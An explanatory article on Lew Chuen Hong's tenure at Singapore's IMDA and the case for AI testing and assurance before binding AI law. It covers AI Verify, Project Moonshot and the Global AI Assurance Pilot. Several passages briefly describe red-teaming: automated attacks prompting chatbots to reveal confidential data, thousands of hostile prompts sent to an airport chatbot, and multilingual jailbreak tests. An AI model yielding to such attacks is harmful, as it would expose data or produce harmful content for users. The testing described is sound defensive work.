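# Lew Chuen Hong's case for testing and assurance over early AI regulation

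## Who is Lew Chuen Hong, and what was his role in Singapore's AI policy?

Lew Chuen Hong, a former naval officer, headed Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) from June 2020 to the end of October 2025. IMDA both promotes and regulates the digital and media industries. Over the same period, Lew was commissioner of the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), the country's data protection regulator. During those years, IMDA wrote much of Singapore's guidance on artificial intelligence (AI) and built open-source software for testing AI systems. Lew presented this work as a way to build trust through testing, technical standards and practical guidelines. In his view, a small country gets more use out of AI if people have good reason to rely on it.

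The European Union, by contrast, passed the AI Act, a "horizontal" law that covers AI across all sectors. Singapore had no such law in January 2025, when Ethos' *Governing AI* (2025), an article for the country's civil servants, explained that the government would keep watching whether it needed one. The article also gives the official case against legislating early, which is that nobody can foresee every risk and a premature law may prove impractical or hard to enforce. This is the position of the government as a whole, and Lew's own remarks on AI emphasise trust more than the dangers of early law.

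### From the navy to IMDA

Lew won a Singapore Armed Forces scholarship in 1995, studied biology at Stanford University and later returned there for a master's degree in management, according to *New Chief Executive appointed to Infocomm Media Development Authority* (2020), the Ministry of Communications and Information's announcement of his appointment. In 2008 he began a spell at the trade ministry, where he pushed policies to help local companies grow, according to *Lew Chuen Hong*, a speaker profile for the Asia Tech x Singapore technology conference. He was Fleet Commander and then, from 2017 to 2020, Chief of Navy. He joined the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) as a deputy chief executive in May 2020 and became chief executive on 20 June.

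Ng Cher Pong, who had headed the National Library Board until then, succeeded Lew on 1 November 2025. The ministry, by then called the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), announced the change that September in *New Chief Executive Appointments in the Infocomm Media Development Authority* (2025).

Lew went into venture capital. His Stanford HAI profile, *Chuen Hong Lew*, describes him as a non-resident fellow at the university's institute for human-centred AI and a partner at Granite Asia, which invests in technology companies. Granite Asia's team page, *Invested for the journey*, lists him as a "Venture Partner", a title that usually means a looser tie to the firm than full partnership.

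### An agency with two jobs

Singapore's IMDA both regulates its industry and helps it grow, jobs that many countries give to separate bodies. The agency was formed in October 2016 by merging a telecommunications authority and a media authority. Tan Kiat How, who became chief executive in January 2017 and preceded Lew in the post, called it a "converged regulator and developer" in the International Institute of Communications' *Q&A with Tan Kiat How*. The IMDA Act 2016, as quoted by the legal website Legal Wires, gives the agency both roles. Its list of functions starts with promoting the industry's efficiency, competitiveness and development, and goes on to include regulating telecommunication systems and media services.

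As chief executive, Lew was responsible for start-up programmes, research funding and technical training, as well as telecoms rules and codes of conduct for social media. IMDA's publicity presents this combination only as an advantage, and the speaker profile calls the agency "interdisciplinary by design". That view has some merit, because officials who work with developers every week learn early which tests are too costly or measure the wrong thing. But an agency that has to make an industry grow also has a reason to regulate it leniently, and the official descriptions of IMDA don't address that concern.

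Lew could not have passed or stopped an AI law, because that power belongs to Parliament. The ministry oversees digital policy, and Tech for Good Institute's *Pathfinding in digital governance* describes IMDA as a statutory board under it, meaning a public body with its own legal identity and staff that answers to a minister. IMDA is governed by a board of 6 to 20 members, and a section of the IMDA Act reproduced by Legal Wires allows the chief executive to hold one of the seats. Another section quoted by Legal Wires says the board decides by a majority of the votes cast. Within these limits, Lew could run the agency, give guidance under existing law through PDPC, and make the public case for both.

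In July 2023, Lew told a conference of the IAPP, an international association of privacy professionals, that the minister had announced a public consultation the day before on draft guidelines for using personal data in AI systems that make recommendations or decisions (Lew, 2023, *Opening remarks for PDPC Commissioner at IAPP Asia Privacy Forum*). Lew's commission handled the draft, and he asked the companies in the room for their comments.

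Lew's colleagues did much of the AI work. Denise Wong, his deputy at PDPC, told Roy Choudhury (2024), in *Denise Wong, Assistant Chief Executive and Deputy Commissioner of PDPC*, that she oversaw data and AI governance policy with the ministry. Ong Chen Hui, another assistant chief executive, developed IMDA's AI testing software, according to Singapore International Cyber Week's *Dr Ong Chen Hui*.

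Lew inherited a policy and then led the agency that extended it, a distinction that official tributes blur. When he left, MDDI wrote that he "drove amendments" to the Personal Data Protection Act (PDPA) and counted "pioneering AI Governance" among his achievements. But an early interview with the IAPP shows that the amendments were already under way when he arrived, and when MCI announced his appointment in 2020, it credited Tan with guiding the first AI framework.

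### The "innovative regulator"

Lew gave that interview a little over six months into the job, and it is the best early record of how he understood his role. It is about data protection and does not mention AI. Parliament had just amended the PDPA to require companies to report data breaches, raise the penalties they faced, and rely less on consumers' consent and more on companies' accountability for what they did with data.

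Lew told the IAPP that "to be an innovative regulator is not an oxymoron." He meant a regulator who leads on practical tools, frameworks and public awareness as well as on the law. Although his commission, the PDPC, had just gained stronger powers, he said, "My aim is actually not to have enforcement outcomes." He explained that by the time a regulator punishes a breach, the data is gone and consumers' trust has suffered. He wanted the penalties to work as a signal and the PDPC to publish guides that would help companies avoid breaches.

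The interview shows that Lew preferred prevention to punishment, but he also defended heavier fines in it. His guides supplemented a statute, and a company that ignored the advice and then lost its customers' data could expect a fine. The interview therefore does not show that he thought prevention works without the threat of punishment. Singapore's general AI frameworks recommend similar care with no dedicated statute behind them, although the PDPA still applies wherever an AI system uses personal data, so applying his remark to AI is an inference.

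### Testing, assurance, standards, guidelines and law

The argument over Singapore's approach turns on five words that people often run together. A child's car seat helps to separate them.

Testing a child car seat means strapping a dummy into it, running it into a barrier and recording the force on the dummy's neck. A standard is the agreed document that sets the crash speed, the type of dummy and the reading that counts as a pass, so that two laboratories get comparable results. It is voluntary until a law or contract refers to it. Assurance is the wider process that lets parents rely on the seat without testing it themselves. It includes the laboratory's report, checks that the factory still builds the seat as tested, and the label on the box. Guidelines are advice, such as a road safety agency's recommendations on which size suits a four-year-old, and a parent who ignores them breaks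 no rule. Binding law requires the child to ride in a seat that meets the standard, with a fine for a driver who has none.

For an AI system, the engineer might measure how often a chatbot gives harmful answers, or whether a program that screens loan applications treats men and women alike. Assurance is harder for AI than for car seats because a company can update its model overnight or put it to a use the tester never considered, while a seat stays as it was when it was crash-tested. According to a session description for the main conference at Asia Tech x Singapore, credible AI testing has to fit the context of use, be transparent, allow independent verification and stay up to date.

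Singapore has two kinds of AI guidelines. The general AI frameworks set out good practice and are not tied to a particular law. PDPC's advisory guidelines explain how an existing law, the PDPA, applies to AI, so a company that disregards them risks breaking that law.

Singapore was still willing to legislate for particular harms while it held off on a general law for AI. Ethos points out that the authorities can already order corrections to false news online, and that the Penal Code punishes threats to distribute intimate images, whether or not AI generated the material. IMDA also worked with binding rules under Lew. Parliament passed an online safety act in 2022, and a code of practice that requires designated social media services to protect their users took effect in July 2023.

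### The frameworks, 2019 to 2025

The main steps in Singapore's AI policy before and during Lew's tenure run as follows.

- January 2019: PDPC, under Tan, released the Model AI Governance Framework, which Ethos counts among the first of its kind in the world. It asks organisations to make AI decisions explainable, transparent and fair, and to keep systems safe and under suitable human control. A second edition followed in 2020.
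- 2022: IMDA brought out AI Verify, a voluntary testing framework with software to go with it. The aim, as Lew put it a year later, was to help companies be more open about how their models perform.
- June 2023: IMDA set up the AI Verify Foundation, a body in which companies and other contributors develop the testing tools together. The date comes from IMDA's *Responsible AI boosts consumer trust and business growth in Singapore* (2024).
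- May 2024: the *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) extended the guidance to systems that produce text, images and other content. Testing and assurance is one of its nine dimensions, next to matters such as accountability, data and incident reporting. In the same month the government made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its national AI safety institute, which Lew went on to co-chair.
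- 2025: IMDA and the Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which tries out testing on AI applications in real use. MDDI's *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo's Fireside Chat at Fortune Brainstorm AI* (2025) links the launch to the AI Action Summit in Paris that February. The purpose was "to test what trust looks like in practice", according to Tan, in *Opening Keynote by SMS Tan Kiat How at ATxSummit Day 2*; Lew's predecessor had by then become a senior minister of state.

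None of these steps created a legal duty. The first gave companies principles, and most of what IMDA added under Lew was meant to help them show they were following such principles.

### What Lew himself has said about AI

Lew ran the agency for more than five years but left a thin public record on AI. His own words appear at length in only two documents. One is the July 2023 speech, which covers AI as one of three concerns about data. The other, which is fuller, is the transcript of a July 2025 panel in Geneva, in Digital Watch's *How to make AI governance fit for purpose?* (2025).

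Lew gave a keynote at a forum in Singapore in December 2024, which Koh, Norhashim and colleagues summarise in their own words in *International AI Coorperation and Governance Forum*. By their account, Lew, a former biology student, compared AI's progress to punctuated equilibrium, the idea that evolution goes through long quiet periods and short bursts of rapid change, and concluded that governance has to adapt at the same pace. The summary gives the general direction of his thinking but not his wording. Lew also held a public conversation with the head of the French AI company Mistral in 2025, but Computer Weekly's *How Mistral is driving growth through open source and enterprise AI* reports only the guest's answers.

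The argument attributed to Lew is also IMDA's, and even his direct quotations partly reflect the institution's language. The 2024 framework for generative AI says in its opening that a trusted ecosystem "gives maximal space for innovation". A year later in Geneva, Lew told the audience that the right guardrails give "maximum space as far as utilisation and adoption is concerned". He may have shaped the framework's text or borrowed from it.

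Lew has made no known statement on AI policy since he left office, either as "Lew Chuen Hong" or as "Chuen Hong Lew". His Stanford profile still describes his former job in the language of that time, with IMDA as a policy maker "driving a trusted Data and AI governance ecosystem". It is unclear whether a year in venture capital has changed his views.

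## Why did Lew put trust and testing before new AI laws?

Lew never set out a full case against early AI legislation, so readers have to assemble one from the 2023 speech and the Geneva panel.

Lew's argument was roughly that AI policy should aim for trust, and that regulation is one means to it. A modest set of guardrails gives people enough confidence to use AI widely. The technology changes every few months and the science of testing it lags behind, so officials should put their effort into helping that science catch up. A small country can't do that by itself, and it suffers if every government writes different rules. Lew made each of these points in some form, but he did not say that broad AI laws should therefore wait. That conclusion is an inference, though a fairly safe one given what his colleagues were telling journalists.

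### Trust as the aim

At the AI for Good conference in Geneva on 10 July 2025, the moderator, Gabriela Ramos, asked Lew how Singapore would advance its "light touch" approach while the technology moved so fast. Lew replied that policymakers perhaps want trust, "not regulation per se", and that the two overlap but are not identical. The quotes come from Digital Watch's transcript, which is rough in places. For example, it has "Project Boonshot" for Project Moonshot, the AI Verify Foundation's testing toolkit.

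Lew had put the same weight on trust two years earlier, in his speech to privacy professionals. He said consumers need to trust that services are secure and use their data responsibly, businesses need that trust before they can use data for new products, and regulators provide the guardrails. He also likened data to capital, rejecting the popular comparison with oil. Unlike oil, which is gone once it is burned, data creates more value the more people share and reuse it. If he is right, a loss of trust reduces the value data can create, because people stop sharing it.

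In Geneva, Lew said that with "just enough" guardrails, companies use AI responsibly, the "derailers" go away, and adoption has the most room to grow. He called this a virtuous cycle. Lew thought that some guardrails make wide use possible, whereas Jennifer Bachus, the American official on the panel, spoke of rules mainly as a burden and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it takes off.

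Lew offered no evidence for the cycle, and he didn't say how much regulation is just enough or how a government could tell. Simon Chesterman of AI Singapore, the government's lead AI programme, described the difficulty in Eco-Business' *Singapore embraces AI to solve everyday problems*. A small jurisdiction that regulates too little exposes its citizens to risk, and one that regulates too much may drive innovation elsewhere.

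Law may also be the better source of trust. In September 2026 Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, compared AI with civil aviation, where thousands of standards and regulations keep people safe and neither passengers nor crew would board without them. The journalist Lee Li Ying (2026) reports in *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* that Teo wrote AI will need "similar set-ups" in time. Most passengers have never read a test report and assume that somebody with legal powers has. A defender of Lew could answer that aviation authorities agree on how to measure whether an aircraft is safe, and Teo herself added that the safeguards for advanced AI still need research and testing.

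### The premise Lew left unstated

In the 2023 speech, Lew said that the science of AI testing "still lags behind AI developments". At the time, AI Verify could check for fairness, explainability and robustness, mainly in models that learn from labelled examples, which left out the popular chatbots of the day. In Geneva, he said that what his audience knew that day was very different from what they had known six months before, and he guaranteed that the frontier would have moved again six months later.

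Neither remark is enough to justify holding back a law, since a fast-moving danger could equally be a reason to hurry. The argument also needs the premise that rules won't work well if governments write them before anyone can measure AI reliably. Lew doesn't state this in either document, but his agency did. The AI Verify Foundation's *Generative AI*, a June 2023 discussion paper by IMDA and the technology company Aicadium, argued that technical tools and standards "need to be ready before regulation can be effective". It noted that developers each used their own benchmarks and that older evaluation methods don't carry over to generative models, whose tasks often have no single right answer. It called work on shared metrics a "no-regrets move", one worth making whatever the government later decides about law. Teo made a similar point on a panel written up by Singapore's Economic Development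 Board (EDB), where she said that regulators who make rules without understanding the technology put themselves in a very difficult position.

A law requiring medical chatbots to be accurate could misfire if laboratories tested accuracy differently. The same chatbot might pass in one laboratory and fail in another because they asked it different questions. The regulator would then struggle to defend a fine in court. Careful companies would pay for tests that prove little, while companies that were careless would look for the laboratory with the easier test.

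But this argument only works against rules about performance. A duty to tell users that they are talking to a machine, or to report serious incidents, needs no benchmark. Lew's own commission enforced a duty of that kind under Singapore's data protection law, which requires companies to report data breaches. Yet IMDA's transparency guidelines for chatbots, which ask organisations to explain what their chatbots can do and where they fall short, are voluntary too. MDDI pointed to them when an MP asked about mandatory disclosure for sensitive uses of AI, such as in healthcare or involving children. Immature testing can't fully explain the choice to keep the guidelines voluntary. The government may also have wanted to spare companies the burden or to see first whether voluntary disclosure is enough.

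The lag in testing also damages the alternative to law, because a customer has little reason to rely on a test that is too unreliable for a court. AI Verify helps companies demonstrate their own claims. It does not define a pass or a fail or certify anything, according to IMDA's slides from late 2023, ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Singapore's Approach to AI Governance*. EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* reports that, after a later pilot, IMDA and the Foundation found that human experts were essential at every stage of testing. A report that looks scientific and gives buyers more confidence than the tests deserve would be a bad outcome for someone whose aim is trust.

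Lew partly answered this in 2023, when he said the lag was the reason for publishing AI Verify's code and setting up a foundation, so that testers around the world could improve the tools. In Geneva, he added that Singapore didn't want to let the perfect get in the way of the good.

Lew could also have argued that mistakes do less harm in a voluntary scheme, because IMDA can fix a bad test in the next software release, while a bad test in a statute binds everyone until Parliament amends it. This is probably his best reply, but it holds only as long as buyers treat the results as provisional. Legislators could also use his maxim about the perfect and the good to argue that a rough law is better than none. In October 2026, IMDA moved to address the weakness in testing by announcing an accreditation scheme for firms that test AI, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026).

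### Heavy lifting

Ramos used the phrase "light touch", and Lew joked that it "actually requires extremely heavy lifting", because the government has to build a whole ecosystem and laws are only part of it. He then described three areas of work.

Lew started with science. Singapore had invested in its Digital Trust Centre, joined the international network of AI safety institutes as a founding member, and brought together more than 100 scientists from East and West to agree on the research priorities in the Singapore Consensus. Lew also wanted his staff to get their "hands dirty". Anyone who builds models, as IMDA does, learns that testing and benchmarking are "not so simple", and that experience helps officials connect what researchers can measure with what companies face when they deploy a system.

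The next step was to involve industry through the AI Verify Foundation, which brings together companies that deploy models, application developers and independent testers. Lew valued Moonshot's open code partly because other small countries may lack the means to build such a toolkit themselves. IMDA also drew what Lew called practical first steps from repeated trials with companies and issued them as guidelines.

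The last line of effort was international standards. Singapore was leading a project in SC 42, the committee that writes AI standards for the international bodies ISO and IEC. It also led the working group on AI in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and worked through the Digital Forum of Small States, an offshoot of a group of 108 small countries at the United Nations.

All this takes money and staff time, so Lew was right that a government can be busy without legislating. But that doesn't show the work achieves what a law would, since it has no effect on a company that ignores the guidelines.

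Ramos later asked the panel what kept them up at night. Lew recalled a saying of Jack Welch, the former head of General Electric, that the end is near when things change faster outside an organisation than inside it. He paired it with the Latin motto *festina lente*, "make haste slowly". He said governments must move fast to seize the opportunities and reduce the risks, but deliberately and without knee-jerk reactions. He admitted that the two ideas conflict. A critic of Singapore could also quote Welch's saying, since it is a warning to slow institutions.

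PDPC's work in 2023 partly illustrates what Lew meant by "deliberate haste". It first published draft guidelines on AI recommendations and decisions, while it kept studying harder questions about generative AI, such as what to do when a model memorises and repeats personal data.

### A small country among large ones

Lew called trust the "North Star" for Singapore "as a small country". Size matters to his argument because a small state has fewer experts and a smaller home market.

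His colleagues made the first point more directly than he did. Lee Wan Sie, IMDA's director for trusted AI and data, said in CNBC's *Singapore is not looking to regulate A.I. just yet* that the government of a small country "may not have all the answers" and so has to work with industry, researchers and other governments. Denise Wong, Lew's deputy at PDPC, described Singapore in DPEX Network's *PDPC's Denise Wong on Building Trust in Singapore's Data and AI Future* as a small country with an open market that has always taken part in global discussions.

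The second point goes back to the 2023 speech, where Lew discussed data protection. By his count, 137 countries had data protection laws with similar principles but different details, and no simple standard for moving data between them was globally accepted. Smaller firms that need foreign markets to grow struggle with this. In Geneva, he extended the concern to AI and said that nobody on the panel wanted the ecosystem to fragment.

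This is a good argument for common standards, but a weaker one for Singapore going without a law. A country can avoid clashing with its trading partners by adopting rules close to theirs. And Singapore has its own law on data protection, the area where rules have been fragmented the longest. Lew's remedy there was to connect countries' different laws through model contract clauses in ASEAN and an international set of privacy rules for companies that transfer data. He didn't suggest that countries should have held off legislating.

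Ausma Bernot, a researcher at Griffith University, told Eco-Business that governments working this closely with technology companies could come to rely on them too much. This is a serious worry for a small state, which needs these partners because it is short of expertise and so has a harder time checking what they say.

### "Not looking at regulation"

Lew's colleagues stated Singapore's position more bluntly than he did. Lee Wan Sie told CNBC in June 2023, a month before Lew's speech, "We are currently not looking at regulating AI." Wong said "We are not looking at regulation" in the Eco-Business article, which appears to date from February 2024, when ASEAN released its guide to AI governance. Lew used the word "balanced" in 2023, and he did not rule out an AI law in the speech or in Geneva.

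Both statements are milder in context. Lee wanted to learn how people use AI before deciding whether to do more, and she said regulation might come later. In slides from the end of that year, IMDA called it "premature to impose hard regulations" and said its focus "for now" was supporting voluntary adoption.

Lee also gave what may be the most persuasive reason for testing before legislating. She said AI Verify might one day help companies show that they comply with legal requirements, and that a regulator who wants to enforce a rule "must know how to do it". On that account, testing lets regulators learn how to enforce rules before introducing them. Wong's reasoning leaned more towards business. She wanted an ecosystem in which companies are comfortable and can innovate and deploy AI safely, "which in turn brings trust". Lew wanted guardrails first and expected adoption to follow.

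### When does "too early" end?

If testing is practice for regulation, the practice should end at some point. *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British technology policy scholar David Collingridge, explains why it is hard to know when. Early in a technology's life, a society can still change the technology's course cheaply but doesn't know what the effects will be. Once the effects are clear, businesses and habits have formed around the technology, and controlling it has become slow and expensive.

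Lew addresses the first half of this dilemma but says little about the second. If the AI frontier moves every six months, as he says, there is always a new system whose effects nobody understands yet, so it could always be too early to regulate. His policy also aims for wide adoption, and the better it works, the sooner hospitals and banks will depend on AI and the harder it will be to change the rules afterwards.

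So far, the reason has held up. More than two years after the slides, an MP asked whether IMDA would require content filters and digital watermarks for high-risk AI tools. MDDI (2026) answered on 25 February that testing standards and technical solutions "are still developing". In May, the opposition MP Sylvia Lim asked what would turn the voluntary framework for AI agents, systems that act with some autonomy, into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors (MDDI, 2026). In July, another MP, Alex Yeo, quoted the updated national AI strategy, under which the government will "regulate or legislate where necessary and effective", and asked for the thresholds for doing so (MDDI, 2026). The ministry has named factors it weighs, including how people deploy the technology, what harm may result and how well existing measures work. These factors are sensible, but a company or citizen can't tell from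 them when the government would make a binding rule.

In October 2026, after Lew had left, the ministry said that existing guidelines cover the risks of AI agents while the government reviews its safeguards, as Elysia Tan (2026) reports in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*. The review includes stronger safeguards for high-risk uses, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). The growing autonomy of AI systems seems to have prompted the review. If so, the government may act because the danger has grown, whether or not the tests are ready, and the premise about measurement would matter less than IMDA suggested in its paper.

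Lew's answer to the timing problem was to invest in the science and make haste slowly. He named no date, test result or type of harm that would make a law timely. A stronger reply would have been that Singapore risks less by waiting because it can legislate quickly when it sees a specific harm. Lim How Khang writes in *Assurance as Infrastructure* that Parliament passed a law against election deepfakes in about five weeks in late 2024. *Governing Intelligence*, an academic study from the same year, describes voluntary or "quasi" regulation backed by a government that is willing and able to intervene.

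That reply works best for foreseeable harms, such as a fake video of a candidate before an election. In *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Manoj Harjani worries more about deliberate attacks that fool AI systems. These attacks are hard to detect, and defences against them are still poor. If one succeeded against driverless vehicles or a face-recognition lock, even a law passed in five weeks would come after the damage.

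### The promoter's view of risk

IMDA is both an economic developer and a regulator, which gives it a reason to find the existing guardrails sufficient. In its 2023 discussion paper, the agency listed these roles along with a third, "social leveller", and hoped that combining them would help it enable safe use of AI. Google, Microsoft and IBM are members of the Foundation that develops the tests. None of this proves that anyone has softened a test, but the people who judge whether the science is ready for binding rules have something to gain from deciding that it isn't yet.

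A law professor at Singapore Management University makes a broader version of the objection in *A Difficult Act to Maintain*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. The professor describes light-touch regulation as "a political and economic settlement" that attracts capital and technology, rather than a neutral position. Harjani puts private AI investment in Singapore at $7.27 billion between 2013 and 2024, the tenth-highest total of any country. The professor suggests that stricter rules for individual sectors may be needed as companies deploy AI on an industrial scale.

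Lew did not address this objection in either document. His closest remark, made in Geneva, was about talent. He said big technology companies were "hoovering up" experts with signing bonuses in the tens of millions of dollars. Government needed some of those people to "look big tech eye to eye", he said, and had to know how companies actually deploy AI. Skilled staff would make it harder for a company to mislead the regulator, but they would not remove the agency's own wish to see the industry grow. Officials who learn the trade alongside companies may also come to share their idea of what is reasonable. A separate body could decide when a voluntary guideline should become binding, but Lew didn't propose one.

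## How does the testing work, and what has it shown?

In Singapore's programme, companies test their own AI systems or hire specialists to do it. IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation supply a checklist, open-source software, written guidance and introductions to testing firms. By May 2026, outside specialists had tested 30 applications under the programme. That is enough to show that this kind of testing is practical, but there is far less public evidence that the tested systems became safer.

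### AI Verify

AI Verify consists of a checklist of good practice and a software toolkit that runs technical tests. The checklist covers 11 principles. For each principle, it lists desired outcomes, the steps a company should take to reach them, and the evidence that would show it took those steps. Under transparency, for example, one step is to write a policy on what to tell consumers about the AI system, and the evidence is the policy document.

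The current checklist in the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* has 106 checks. The toolkit's standard reports add technical tests for three of the principles.

| Principle | What it covers | Checks | Technical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Telling people affected by the system what they need to know | 15 | No |
| Explainability | Finding which factors led to a decision | 1 | Yes |
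| Reproducibility | Getting consistent results again | 10 | No |
| Safety | Preventing harm to people | 17 | No |
| Security | Keeping out unauthorised users | 14 | No |
| Robustness | Coping with attacks and unexpected input | 10 | Yes |
| Fairness | Avoiding unintended discrimination | 6 | Yes |
| Data governance | Quality and origin of the data | 4 | No |
| Accountability | Having people who answer for the system | 14 | No |
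| Human agency and oversight | Letting people step in and take control | 9 | No |
| Inclusive growth and well-being | Benefits to society and the environment | 6 | No |

IMDA designed the technical tests for older kinds of AI, such as a model that sorts loan applicants into good and bad risks. A bank loads the model and a set of past cases into the toolkit, which feeds data to the model and examines its answers without looking at its inner workings. The AI Verify Foundation's *How It Works* calls this black-box testing. The explainability test estimates how much each factor, such as income or age, contributed to a decision. The robustness test feeds in unexpected data. For the fairness test, the bank names the sensitive attributes, such as sex, and the toolkit compares the model's decisions with the correct ones for each group.

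Suppose the model wrongly rejects 12% of the women who would have repaid a loan, but 6% of the men. AI Verify would show the gap, but not whether it is acceptable. The Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Verify*, an analysis of the first version, explains that IMDA set no thresholds because AI and the methods for testing it were changing quickly. IMDA intended to add thresholds for particular contexts later.

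At the end, the toolkit produces a report with the test results and a list of the documents that the bank could or couldn't show. The bank can do all this on its own computers, so it doesn't have to share its model or customer data. Unless it chooses to bring in an outside auditor, customers have to trust it to pick suitable data and to tell them about a bad result. The document checks are weaker evidence than the tests, because a bank's staff may ignore even an excellent policy.

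### Project Moonshot

A chatbot writes free text, so comparing its answers with a list of correct decisions rarely works. The AI Verify Foundation's Project Moonshot (2024) tests applications built on large language models in two other ways. For benchmarking, the software sends the chatbot a standard set of questions and scores the replies against prepared answers or criteria. Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make the system misbehave, for instance by prompting it to reveal confidential data. Moonshot automates some of these attacks and puts the results in a standard report.

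Benchmarks make it easy to compare models, but they may be a poor guide to how a finished product will perform. *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models*, from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), explains that a model can do well on a public test and still fail once a company connects it to its own documents and adds its own safeguards. IMDA's next project therefore tested whole applications.

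### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

By the end of May 2025, less than four months after the pilot's launch in Paris, 16 specialist firms had tested 17 generative AI applications. About half of the 33 participating organisations were based in Singapore, and the others came from eight places, including Germany, Taiwan and the United States, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025). Some companies found their own tester, and the Foundation matched the rest with one. Each application had to be in use or being prepared for use, and its tester could not be the organisation that built or deployed it.

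Most of the applications were fairly modest tools, such as an email writer for wealth managers and a coding assistant. Twelve served a company's own staff, and in 12 a person was involved before the output took effect. Inaccuracy was the most common risk, in 15 applications, followed by harmful content and breaches of industry rules, in nine each. Only three used AI agents.

PRISM Eval and Guardrails AI both tested Changi Airport's chatbot. PRISM Eval sent it thousands of hostile prompts to see whether it would produce harmful content. Guardrails AI invented different kinds of traveller and generated large numbers of realistic questions they might ask, checking for made-up answers and needless refusals. Checking for refusals matters because a chatbot could avoid causing harm by refusing every question, but it would then be useless.

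Testers used standard benchmarks for only five of the 17 applications. More often they wrote questions for the particular application or simulated unusual situations, and for 13 of the 17 they had trouble finding or creating suitable test data. Most testers ran the tests on their own commercial platforms, so the pilot provides little evidence of how well Moonshot works.

Human experts are the most reliable markers of test answers, but they are slow and expensive, so most testers had a language model do much of the marking and used people to check it. The Foundation accepts that this is often unavoidable but warns that the model can mark badly without anyone noticing.

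Most testers ran only a few hundred test cases, because deciding what to test had used up much of the time. If a tester draws 300 cases at random from real use and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. Catching a failure that occurs in 0.01% of cases with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 92,000 random prompts, not the 10,000 or so that Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI gives in a guest article in the pilot report. With 10,000, the chance of seeing even one such failure is about 63%. Two of the pilot's testers ran tens or hundreds of thousands of cases, so much larger tests are possible.

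The pilot produced useful advice on how to test but no public record of how well the 17 applications performed, because IMDA and the Foundation "sought no access to the actual results".

### A hospital checks its summaries

Changi General Hospital, a public hospital in Singapore, had built an application that reads the reports from a patient's colonoscopy and tissue samples. It uses a version of the language model Claude to pick out eight facts, such as the number and size of the polyps, and to recommend follow-up under American medical guidelines. A mistake could lead a doctor to call the patient back too late.

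The hospital had been scoring the summaries with an off-the-shelf measure of overall quality. Such a score can be high even when a summary gets the number of polyps wrong, which may be the most important fact. SoftServe, the consulting firm that tested the application, assessed the facts and the recommendation separately, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025).

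The hospital's team and medical experts prepared the correct answers for about 100 anonymised reports. SoftServe then wrote scripts to compare the application's eight facts and its recommendation with those answers. Another script turned the medical guidelines into rules and checked whether the recommendation followed from the facts the application extracted. The scripts also looked for contradictions, such as a summary with no adenomas (a type of polyp) but a size for the largest one. The work took the two teams about 30 hours.

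The application sometimes got a fact wrong and still made the right recommendation, because more than one finding can lead to the same advice. Anyone who checked only the recommendation would have missed the error, and the same mistake might change the advice for another patient. The testers also found that their rules left out some unusual cases. They had planned to check the experts' answers for contradictions but did not get to it during the pilot.

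The accuracy scores are confidential. Even with a perfect score on 100 reports, the application could still have had an error rate of about 3%, and the case study acknowledges that 100 documents can't capture the variety of real reports. The hospital had hoped to use the application widely without a person checking every summary, but the case study concludes that a medical expert has to stay involved. That conclusion is sensible and probably the most valuable result of the exercise for the hospital.

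### Testing models in Asian languages

Developers train and test their models mostly in English, so safeguards may be weaker in other languages. IMDA and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit testing organisation, looked for such weaknesses in a red-teaming challenge in November 2024. More than 350 people from nine Asia-Pacific countries tried to get four models (Aya, Claude, Llama and SEA-LION) to produce cultural stereotypes in English and other languages, according to IMDA's *Singapore announces new AI Safety initiatives at the global AI Action Summit* (2025). For example, a participant might ask in Malay which of two job applicants seems more honest and see whether the answer depends on the applicants' ethnicity.

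This is a good way to find faults that an English-speaking engineer would not think of. It doesn't measure how often ordinary users would encounter them, because the participants were trying to provoke the models. IMDA planned to use the data to develop benchmarks and automated tests for the region.

Singapore also worked with Japan and other members of the international network of AI safety institutes on a joint test in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Language and technical experts checked whether the models' safeguards held for violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, privacy and jailbreaking, or tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. The exercise was also meant to give the institutes common methods, because results in different languages are hard to compare if testers mark the answers differently.

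IMDA published reports on both exercises in February 2025, so outsiders can examine their methods, unlike the pilot's results, which are confidential. Companies have since run into the same language problem. The technology arm of the Thai bank Kasikorn had an internal chatbot tested in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Roman letters.

### Research priorities and a common standard

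The Singapore Consensus, which Lew cited in Geneva, came out of a meeting of researchers in April 2025. It groups the research they considered most urgent into three areas: assessing the risks of AI systems, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are in use. Risk assessment bears most directly on testing because it includes better ways to measure what a system can do and how it might cause harm. The document sets a research agenda but doesn't give companies a test to run.

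Companies in the pilot had a more immediate need for different testers to reach the same result on the same system, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *What’s next?*. Without that consistency, a buyer can't compare two products.

Singapore has taken this problem to SC 42, the international AI standards committee. In April 2026, under Lew's successor Ng Cher Pong, IMDA hosted the committee's meeting, where delegates were due to discuss a standard that Singapore had proposed for benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI. According to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), the draft, ISO/IEC 42119-8, builds on AI Verify, IMDA's guide to testing language-model applications and the experience of companies in the programme. It is meant to make results easier to reproduce and compare. If other countries adopt it, a company could use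 similar test evidence in several markets, though the standard would not necessarily specify what results are good enough.

### From pilot to permanent programme

On 7 July 2025, while Lew was still in charge, IMDA and the Foundation turned the pilot into a permanent scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. Companies apply, choose a tester after commercial discussions, and have up to three months to finish the work. Limited funding is available. In return, companies write a case study, which the Foundation publishes. Taking part does not give an application regulatory approval.

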